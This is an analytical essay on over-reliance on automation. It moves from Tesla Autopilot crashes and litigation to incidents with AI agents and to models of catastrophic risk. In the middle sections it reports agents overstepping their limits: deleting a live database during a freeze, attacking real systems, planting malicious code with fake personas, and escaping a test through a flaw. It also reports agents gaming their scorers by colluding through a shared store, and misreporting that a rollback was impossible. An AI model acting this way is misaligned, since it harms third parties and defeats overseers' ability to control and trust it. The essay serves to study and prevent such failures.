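A Tesla on Autopilot keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary. Crashes in which drivers had not done so led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to investigate.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation in April 2024, covers 956 reported crashes. The investigators set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too thin. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

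- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car slid off a slippery road, in conditions in which Tesla advised against using the system.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

The last group resembles the Royal Majesty case, in which the officers didn't notice that their receiver had changed modes. A firm enough pull on the wheel turned off the automatic steering, but the cruise control maintained the car's speed.

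NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) details the frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. A car at 60 miles an hour covers about 440 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the incidents where the driver's response was known, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

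These drivers contributed to the crashes by not paying attention, but they had met Tesla's own test for attention, which for years relied on detecting small forces on the steering wheel. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for switching off when a driver tried to adjust the steering, because this discouraged people from taking part in the driving. Other makers' systems paused during the adjustment and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" was also a problem because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words like "assist".

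NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Tesla's Autopilot and what it could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse had apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, more than two million, to improve the warnings. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to see whether the recall had worked.

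### Benavides v. Tesla

One evening in 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped it and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo.

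McGee had made many mistakes. He was using Autopilot on a two-lane road with cross traffic, which the instructions warned against, and he had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. Drivers who ignored the system's warnings for too long got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. McGee had collected 23 of these in the three months he had owned the car, including one on that drive.

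But a strikeout lasted only until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. The plaintiffs argued that this was far too weak and that Tesla should have kept people from turning on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted both arguments. Tesla has to pay about $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

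In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, and that the plaintiffs' experts could not name one with all the features they wanted. It also argued that evidence about its handling of crash data and about Elon Musk's public statements had unfairly turned the jury against it.

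McGee's admission shows that his inattention was necessary for the crash, but not that it was the only cause. The strikeout is better evidence of whether something else contributed. If it had lasted for the rest of the journey, Autopilot would have been off when he dropped the phone. He might have reached for it anyway, as drivers in ordinary cars do, or he might have been slower to take his eyes off the road, knowing that nothing else was steering. Nobody can settle this, and Tesla has a point when it calls the experts' opinions speculative. Its argument about the cars of 2019 is weaker, because a longer lockout did not require a new invention.

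Juries divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100% to decide who pays, and the shares don't measure how much each party caused the crash. If the crash needed both the distracted driver and the weak lockout, removing either would have prevented it. Marquette University Law School points out that the victim in most fatal Autopilot crashes is the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. In those states, Tesla would have owed nothing for the same weakness in the same car if the victim had been the driver.

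In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict (Electrek, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups backed the company in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to roughly $170 million.

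The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still undecided on 9 November 2026, when Curley reported Tesla's latest filing (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

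### Would better models end the problem?

A common answer to these problems is that the systems will improve, and that nobody would need to check a system that made no errors. The systems have already improved. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical tools on several medical benchmarks. The usual reply is that people check a more reliable system less, so the remaining errors do more damage.

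Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and its user misses one error in five. Then 2% of decisions are wrong. If a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases but the user stops checking altogether, 1% of decisions are wrong. This is still an improvement, but wrong decisions fall by only half while the system's errors fall by 90%, because the user no longer catches any of them.

If users miss a share *m* of the errors, a system that cuts errors by a factor of more than 1/*m* is safer per decision even if all checking stops. Users who miss one error in five would need more than a fivefold improvement, and a very careful user who misses only one in 50 would need more than a fiftyfold one. The reply is therefore strongest for people who check well now, such as an expert radiologist. It is very weak for a lawyer who files citations unread, because he already does no checking and a better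 model can only help him.

Evidence that reliability weakens checking is also more limited than people tend to assume. In the flight-simulator experiment described earlier, participants missed more faults when the software's reliability never changed, but it made no difference whether that reliability was high or low. Dratsch's radiologists all started with ten correct suggestions, so their results can't show whether a few early mistakes would have made them more careful. People would quite plausibly stop checking a system that is right 99.9% of the time, but a direct test would have to vary the reliability of the advice and measure how often people check it.

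The calculation also covers only a single decision. If a new version cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% but its convenience leads people to use it for 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000, the number of bad decisions rises from 20 to 100. Charlotin's database grew tenfold while models were improving, and wider use is the most likely reason. People may also start to use a better system for harder or more dangerous tasks. McGee used a system meant for divided highways on a road with a stop sign.

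In the Oxford study, by contrast, many participants would have done better if they had relied on the chatbot more, or at least on its correct suggestions. Giving the models more medical knowledge would not have helped much, because on some scenarios they scored above 80% on related exam questions while fewer than 20% of their users got the answer right. A model that interviewed patients properly and gave one clear recommendation might help a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* measures whether current models ask the key questions before they give advice, and whether a short instruction makes a difference.

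Tesla argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting countless others. That could well be true, and comparing crash rates for similar cars on similar roads, with and without Autopilot, would help considerably in testing it. NHTSA found that Tesla's data were inadequate for calculating reliable rates, because the company mostly learned of crashes in which a device such as an airbag went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

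## What happens when AI agents act on users' mistakes?

A lawyer who gets an invented case from a chatbot can still look it up before he files it. That review is a safeguard, even though nobody designed it as one. With an AI agent, the chance to review may disappear. If the user words an instruction badly or grants too many permissions, the agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone has read its plan.

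Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system to "clear out the old test orders". She has one database for tests and another, with a similar name, for real customers. If a chatbot writes a command that names the wrong database, she still has to run it herself, which gives her a chance to notice the error. An agent with access to both databases would run the command itself. Her mistake, a vague instruction, is the same in both cases, so *u* in the earlier model has not changed, but *b*, the chance that a mistake leads to harm, is higher with the agent.

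Agents also take many steps for each instruction, so small risks add up, as with Slotin's repeated experiments. If each of 200 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of at least one wrong step is about 18%. Most wrong steps do little harm if someone can undo them. The damage depends largely on what the agent can access and whether anything blocks it.

### From instruction to damage

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that the deletion happened on the ninth day of a 12-day experiment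 and that the agent also created more than 4,000 fictitious user records.

Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes was clear, but as Medsker and Virmani point out, the agent could override it. The agent could not have changed the live database if its right to do so had been removed. Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company introduced automatic separation afterwards. It also improved its rollback function, which restores an earlier version, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

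Lemkin's clearest mistake came after the deletion, when he asked the agent whether he could get the data back and accepted its answer that a rollback would not work. He later recovered the data manually. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

The agent also generated an explanation of its behaviour, which included the claim that it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its own actions much as it can invent a plausible court case. Medsker and Virmani therefore want systems to log each action as it happens.

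A year later, specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, set agents a challenge on a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. They also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do.

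In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But they did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. It had not been clear to AISI that models trained to behave well would need this spelled out. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed it until a general security alert on 28 July.

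| | Replit, July 2025 | AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Clear: change nothing | Incomplete: no rule on how to use the internet |
| Permission | Could change the live database | Open internet, with attack filters off |
| Action | Deleted the database | Tried to plant malicious code in a public project |
| Missing interlock | Separation of development and live data | Narrow network access and live monitoring |
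| Damage | Data lost until the user restored it | None found |

A more careful prompt might have helped AISI, but Lemkin's prompt was already careful. Two things outside the agents' control limited the damage: a recoverable copy of the data in Lemkin's case and a suspicious maintainer in AISI's. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

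### Why approval prompts wear out

An obvious interlock is to make the agent ask before it acts, as Amazon said Kiro does by default. Medsker and Virmani argue that most such checks are little more than a checkbox. A useful check would tell the user why the agent proposes an action and whether it is reversible. It would also give the user enough time to think, and a refusal would physically stop the action.

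Even a well-designed approval prompt can lose its effect through repetition. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 would cause damage. A user who takes 30 seconds to check each request spends 50 minutes a day and finds a dangerous one about once every ten days. If she starts clicking "yes" without reading, she saves that time and will probably see no ill effects for a week or more. The Therac-25 operators got used to pressing "P" in much the same way.

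A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are tired, because in this example a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests and a careless one 100%. The share of dangerous requests that users refuse would be more informative. A company could measure that by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

The agent could also ask less often. If two of the 100 daily requests involve something irreversible, it could ask about just those, and the careful user would spend one minute a day answering instead of 50. This works only if the agent correctly identifies which actions are irreversible. The shop owner's agent might treat the deletion as trivial because it had mistaken the customers' orders for test data. Backups protect better against such mistakes because they make more actions reversible.

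Asking for permission also achieves nothing if no person answers. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, the agent often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. An office could create the same situation if, to save time, it let one program approve another's requests.

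### When the testers make the mistake

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

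In these exercises, the models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Anthropic and its partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. According to the prompt, the models had none, but the machines were connected. The prompt also set no limits on where to look, and in one exercise the fictional company shared its name with a real website. The earliest break-ins dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

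All six runs had these setup errors in common, but the three models responded differently as signs emerged that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's reasoning had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
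- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

None of this would have happened if the machines had been offline. It is hard to call the models' first steps a failure to stay within scope, because their instructions described a sealed exercise and told them to break in. Opus 4.7's decision to continue is easier to call one, because by then it had the information it needed to stop, and another model in a similar position did stop.

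Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as intended. Anthropic sells the models, so this conclusion serves its interests. But it also published the details that count against the conclusion, and conceded that Mythos 5 did not behave ideally in going as far as it did.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way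 to message one another through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had made at least two setup errors. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness that the agent had to exploit could not be exploited, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. The shared store was also not designed to keep its users apart. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat, and so found the other agents, were usually those with impossible tasks.

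The agents then did much that these errors don't explain. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Much of the effort was pointless, because the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, and OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's own models used a connection that someone had left open.

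OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigation's published text, although the investigators state that they flagged any important cuts. The three investigators also had far too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The 700 agents that took part were the vast majority of those using the message board at the time of the attack, and many of the others may no longer have been running, so the totals do not show that 500 agents refused to take part.

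According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs those incidents came from.

### Do more capable agents keep to their limits better?

Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped, which suggests that newer models are more likely to stop. But Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents in different exercises, and that it would need more tests to be confident.

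OpenAI reported a clearer improvement, describing GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In realistic office and browsing tasks, it found Astra significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI comparison in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

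AISI's results, published on 28 September 2026, suggest the opposite. AISI looked for cases where models, without being asked, carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

The tests ran entirely in simulation, on a pre-release version of Astra with its cyberattack filters switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed an attack. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The 29.2% is therefore useful for comparing Astra with the two older models, but it is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would attack someone.

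Even that comparison mixes willingness with ability. Suppose two models each start an attack in 30% of runs, but one finishes 21% of the attacks it starts and the other finishes 97%. They would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, very close to AISI's figures, despite being equally willing. AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that ability is not the whole explanation. But greater ability alone would still make the same excess permission more dangerous, because a model that tries no more often than its predecessor would succeed more often.

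OpenAI and AISI could both be right, since they tested different situations. An agent may respect its limits while it can make progress within them and exceed them when it gets stuck. That would fit the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of impossible tasks, and AISI's incident in July, in which the task was hard and sometimes looked unsolvable. It fits the July incident only partly, because in some runs the agent exceeded its limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

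Clearer instructions did not fully solve the problem either. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but according to Help Net Security, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

AISI's own incident in July allows a rough comparison between companies. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used.

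OpenAI's next model also gave reason to doubt that models are getting steadily better at staying within their authorised scope. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within scope in internal tests. If so, the tests worked as intended, and OpenAI found the problem before any customer could.

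OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, with stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. In AISI results published on 1 December, a pre-release version broke into a well-defended simulated network in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But AISI had told the models to break in, so the test does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra keeps to its limits better than the model OpenAI shelved.

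### Access control or the agent's choice?

Some people see all these cases as ordinary access-control errors. A program should have only the rights it needs, and if someone gives it more, that person or their employer has made the mistake. Medsker and Virmani take a version of this view, arguing that an agent's decision to delete a database comes from permissions, training and a deployment that people chose, and that calling the agent "autonomous" hides those choices.

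AISI's test in December supports this view. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports another setup error, a wrongly configured router that let the models start with more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended. This time the internet was off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error may have made the test easier, but it did not put anyone outside the test at risk.

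The opposing view is that the agent's choice is itself a cause. The best evidence is that models behaved differently in the same tests. Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, so the permissions alone can't explain the result. AISI seems to have moved towards this view. Its first report stressed that AISI's own choices had partly enabled the behaviour in July, while the follow-up AISI lists for October is titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. OpenAI also says Astra needed protection against both unauthorised actions and abuse by customers.

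An agent's bad choice can be counted as a separate cause without blaming the software. It is a form of technical immaturity, because a developer trained the agent, and most of these cases combine that immaturity with user error. But an access-control error is more serious with an agent than with an ordinary program, because an agent stuck on a hard task may find the extra permission and use it, while a backup script with permission to delete everything still runs only the steps it was given.

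In the earlier model, the risk from errors is *ub*, where *u* is the chance that someone's mistake leaves an opening and *b* is the chance that the agent misuses it. In AISI's simulation, *b* was 4.6 times as high for Astra as for Sol. Careful setup would more than offset that difference if it cut *u* to a tenth of its value. The setup is also easier to verify, because an engineer can check in an afternoon whether a machine is connected to the internet, but nobody can yet check a model's future choices so directly.

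This reasoning assumes that only people create openings. OpenAI's agents created part of their opening themselves by exploiting a flaw that the company's staff did not know about, so a more capable agent may find openings that nobody left for it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

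The shop owner can't do much about how her agent makes decisions, but she can block its access to the customer database and store a backup where it can't reach it. The company that sells her the agent can make both the default and refuse to release a model that ignores its limits in testing.

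## Do experience and rules make a technology safe, and what if one mistake is irreversible?

If a shop owner has a backup, she can restore a lost customer database and narrow the agent's access, and she is unlikely to repeat the mistake. Airlines and nuclear plants also became safer by learning from failures, though people died in theirs. This works only if somebody survives the failure and can do better next time. A few researchers have tried to calculate what would happen with a technology that allowed no second attempt.

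### Fewer crashes, fewer reactor accidents

Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety* (2024) the number of passenger boardings per passenger death on commercial flights worldwide.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
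| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years. In a year with 4.5 billion boardings, about as many as in 2019, nearly 13,000 passengers would die at the earliest rate and about 330 at the latest rate.

Experience with aircraft can't be the whole explanation. In 2018–2022 the risk was more than thirty times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same models. Training, maintenance and government inspection differ much more between countries. This gap fits the view that rules matter, but richer countries also tend to have better airports and air traffic control, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

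In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette studied nuclear power accidents that cost more than $20 million. The number of these accidents per reactor has fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. They expected the rate to settle at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide.

The costs are less reassuring. Chernobyl and Fukushima, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in March 2011, together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. In the data since 1979, the chance that an accident costs more than a large amount *x* falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.6. If α is 0.5, accidents 100 times as costly are only ten times as rare, so in total they do ten times as much damage as the smaller ones. A count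 of accidents therefore mostly reflects those that contribute least to the total damage.

Chernobyl's reactor had design faults that engineers have since corrected, and Fukushima's owner had not protected the plant against a large enough wave. Defenders of nuclear power can therefore argue that these disasters are weak evidence about the risk of a modern reactor on high ground. But investigators can find particular causes like these for almost any large accident afterwards, and the next one will presumably have its own. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, without allowing for improvements made since 2011.

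A single accident can change such estimates greatly. In a 2014 paper, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used a statistical model that gives more weight to recent events, and found that Fukushima alone raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year tenfold. The data therefore can't show whether large accidents are following the same downward trend as small ones.

This problem is much smaller in aviation, because a crash can kill only the people on board and those it hits. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Because the harm from any one crash is limited, fewer crashes mean fewer deaths.

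A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of an event is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. No nuclear weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion in about 80 years. At the usual 95% confidence, that record alone rules out only an annual chance above 3.7%. The engineering of the weapons, such as their locks, gives us other reasons to think the chance is lower.

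### What people need in order to learn

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA.

The United crew had survived, and their lesson applied exactly to the TWA flight, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. In 1976 NASA, the US space agency, began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from all airlines. To encourage honesty, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The programme has received about two million reports. American regulators also required large airliners to carry an alarm that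 warns the crew when the ground is too close, so safety no longer depended only on all pilots hearing about every misunderstanding.

Failures also have to be frequent enough to show a pattern. The Comet had made too few pressurised flights for its makers to see that the cabins wore out. Nuclear engineers can study many small faults but few meltdowns.

Finally, the lessons from one version have to apply to the next. Boeing's 737 had carried passengers for half a century when the company introduced the MAX, a new version with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The long safety record of the older versions made the MAX look more familiar than it was. Pilots who knew the older 737s had never encountered this software, and most had not heard of it. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

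### Does AI allow the same kind of learning?

People have survived nearly all the AI failures described so far and could learn from them. AWS restored its service and Lemkin recovered his database. Even after the fatal crashes with Autopilot, investigators, regulators and other drivers could respond.

AI failures are also frequent, as the thousands of court decisions about invented citations show. But people may learn little about rare failures from frequent ones. On 20 April 2010, company executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury, when the well blew out and killed 11 people. The crew had learned to prevent falls and crushed fingers, but preventing a blowout takes different precautions. Lawyers could likewise stop citing invented cases without anyone learning how to keep an AI agent inside its test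 environment.

Reporting rules for AI exist but mostly concern serious harm. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were near misses of the kind that pilots report to NASA, but they injured nobody, so the law probably would not have required a report.

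The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models. Signatories report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators examine their models. Both sets of rules send reports to officials, who don't have to pass the details on to rival companies. California will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Several developers exchange information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but they decide what to share. A developer could still, like TWA, be unaware of a problem that a rival has already had.

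The condition AI meets least well is that lessons from one version must apply to the next. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model stays at the top of its capability rankings for a median of about seven weeks. An accident investigation that takes a year would therefore finish about seven leading models later. If the investigation found that the model tended to ignore a certain kind of instruction, later models might not have that flaw, or might have a worse one.

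This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem. Companies often keep using a model after a rival has overtaken it, and a developer usually trains its new models with many of the same methods, so some lessons carry over. Lessons about a model's surroundings last longer still. Separate backups, narrow permissions and a second person's approval would have helped with last year's agent and will help with next year's. The lessons that last longest are those that assume least about how the model behaves. They help the shop owner more than they help a developer who has to predict what its next model will do.

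### Five hundred buttons

All of this assumes that someone survives the first serious failure and can learn from it. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so people would have to prevent it without having seen one. To show how quickly small risks add up, Torres imagines a world of ten billion people in which 500 have a "doomsday button" and each of those 500 has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident.

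The world survives the decade only if all 500 avoid the mistake. The chance of that is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, which leaves a 99.3% chance of disaster. It would not help if all 500 were kind and peaceful, because Torres sees no connection between people's moral character and how well they avoid errors. (Torres does suggest that more intelligent people might have fewer accidents.)

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on three assumptions. One is that people err independently. Suppose instead that the buttons all run the same software, and people press them only if a faulty update confuses everyone at once. If there is a 1% chance of such an update in a decade, each person's risk is still 1%, but the world's risk is now also 1%. In reality only some causes would be shared, so the world's risk would lie somewhere between 1% and 99%. Shared causes offer little reassurance,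 though, if they also make each person more likely to err.

The calculation also treats the risk as constant. With only five buttons, the chance of disaster is about 5% in the first decade, but over a thousand years it reaches the same 99.3%. If people learned enough to halve the risk every decade, the total risk would stay limited, and the world would have a 90% chance of never ending this way. With 500 buttons, the same rate of learning would come too late, and the chance of permanent survival would be less than one in 20,000. Learning can therefore greatly improve the odds, but it has to start before many people hold the technology. People would also have to learn from near misses, such as someone reaching for the button and stopping.

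The third assumption is that no safeguard stops an accidental press from causing the disaster. An interlock that blocked 999 of every 1,000 accidental presses would reduce the chance of disaster from 99.3% to 0.5% per decade. The chance over a thousand years would still be about 39%, so the designers would have to keep improving the interlock or reduce the number of buttons. Some technologies have no interlock. A hobbyist's laboratory, for example, has no device that recognises a dangerous virus and keeps it from leaving the building.

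### How long would a civilisation last?

The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the same idea into a general model. Let *E* be the number of people, groups or states that could end a civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. *P* includes malice, but also ineptitude and designs that do not fail safely. The chance that the civilisation lasts *y* years is

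(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*),

and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. Torres's world has an *E* of 500 and a *P* of about one in 1,000, so its median lifetime is only 1.4 years.

Sotos thinks biotechnology could make *E* very large, because people want it for medicine and the same methods could produce a deadly virus. To estimate how many people might be able to use a future technique, he searched a medical database for articles published from 2008 to 2015 on genetic techniques. He found about 1.56 million different author names, and nearly 180,000 of them appeared on five or more articles.

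With an *E* of 10,000 and a *P* of one in ten million, the median lifetime is about 700 years, and the chance of disaster reaches 1% after ten years. If *E* rose to a million, perhaps because hospitals everywhere employed people to write viruses that attack cancer, *P* would have to fall below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk at 1%. Sotos doubts that *P* could fall that low, given human nature.

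Growth in *E* shortens these times further. If the number of people with such power grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. Half of the remaining civilisations fail in each median lifetime, so only one in 2⁸⁰, or roughly one in 10²⁴, would survive 80 median lifetimes. Sotos suggests this may be why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations.

These results depend on a *P* that nobody has measured. Publishing an article on genetics does not mean that someone could make and release a virus capable of ending civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms today. The model also assumes that such a weapon never fails, and it leaves out how people might change after a near miss. Vaccines and other defences could bring *E* back down. Sotos replies that a defence has to be manufactured and distributed before the virus spreads, and that each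 new kind of attack might need a different one. This is a fair point about viruses, but *P* and *E* remain just as hard to estimate.

He also claims that if *P* varies around the same average, survival is less likely than the model suggests. This is true when *P* differs from person to person, because one reckless person can shorten the civilisation's life more than one careful person can extend it, but not when everyone shares the same risk and we are unsure what it is. Suppose it is a toss-up whether all 500 of Torres's button holders have a 2% chance of error per decade or all have none. The average is still 1%, but the world now has a 50% chance of surviving the decade instead of 0.7%. Our ignorance of *P* is therefore a reason to distrust predictions of almost certain doom, although a 50% risk would still be appalling.

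### A danger hidden in the technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a case in which, unlike in the button example, nobody knows what the technology does. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

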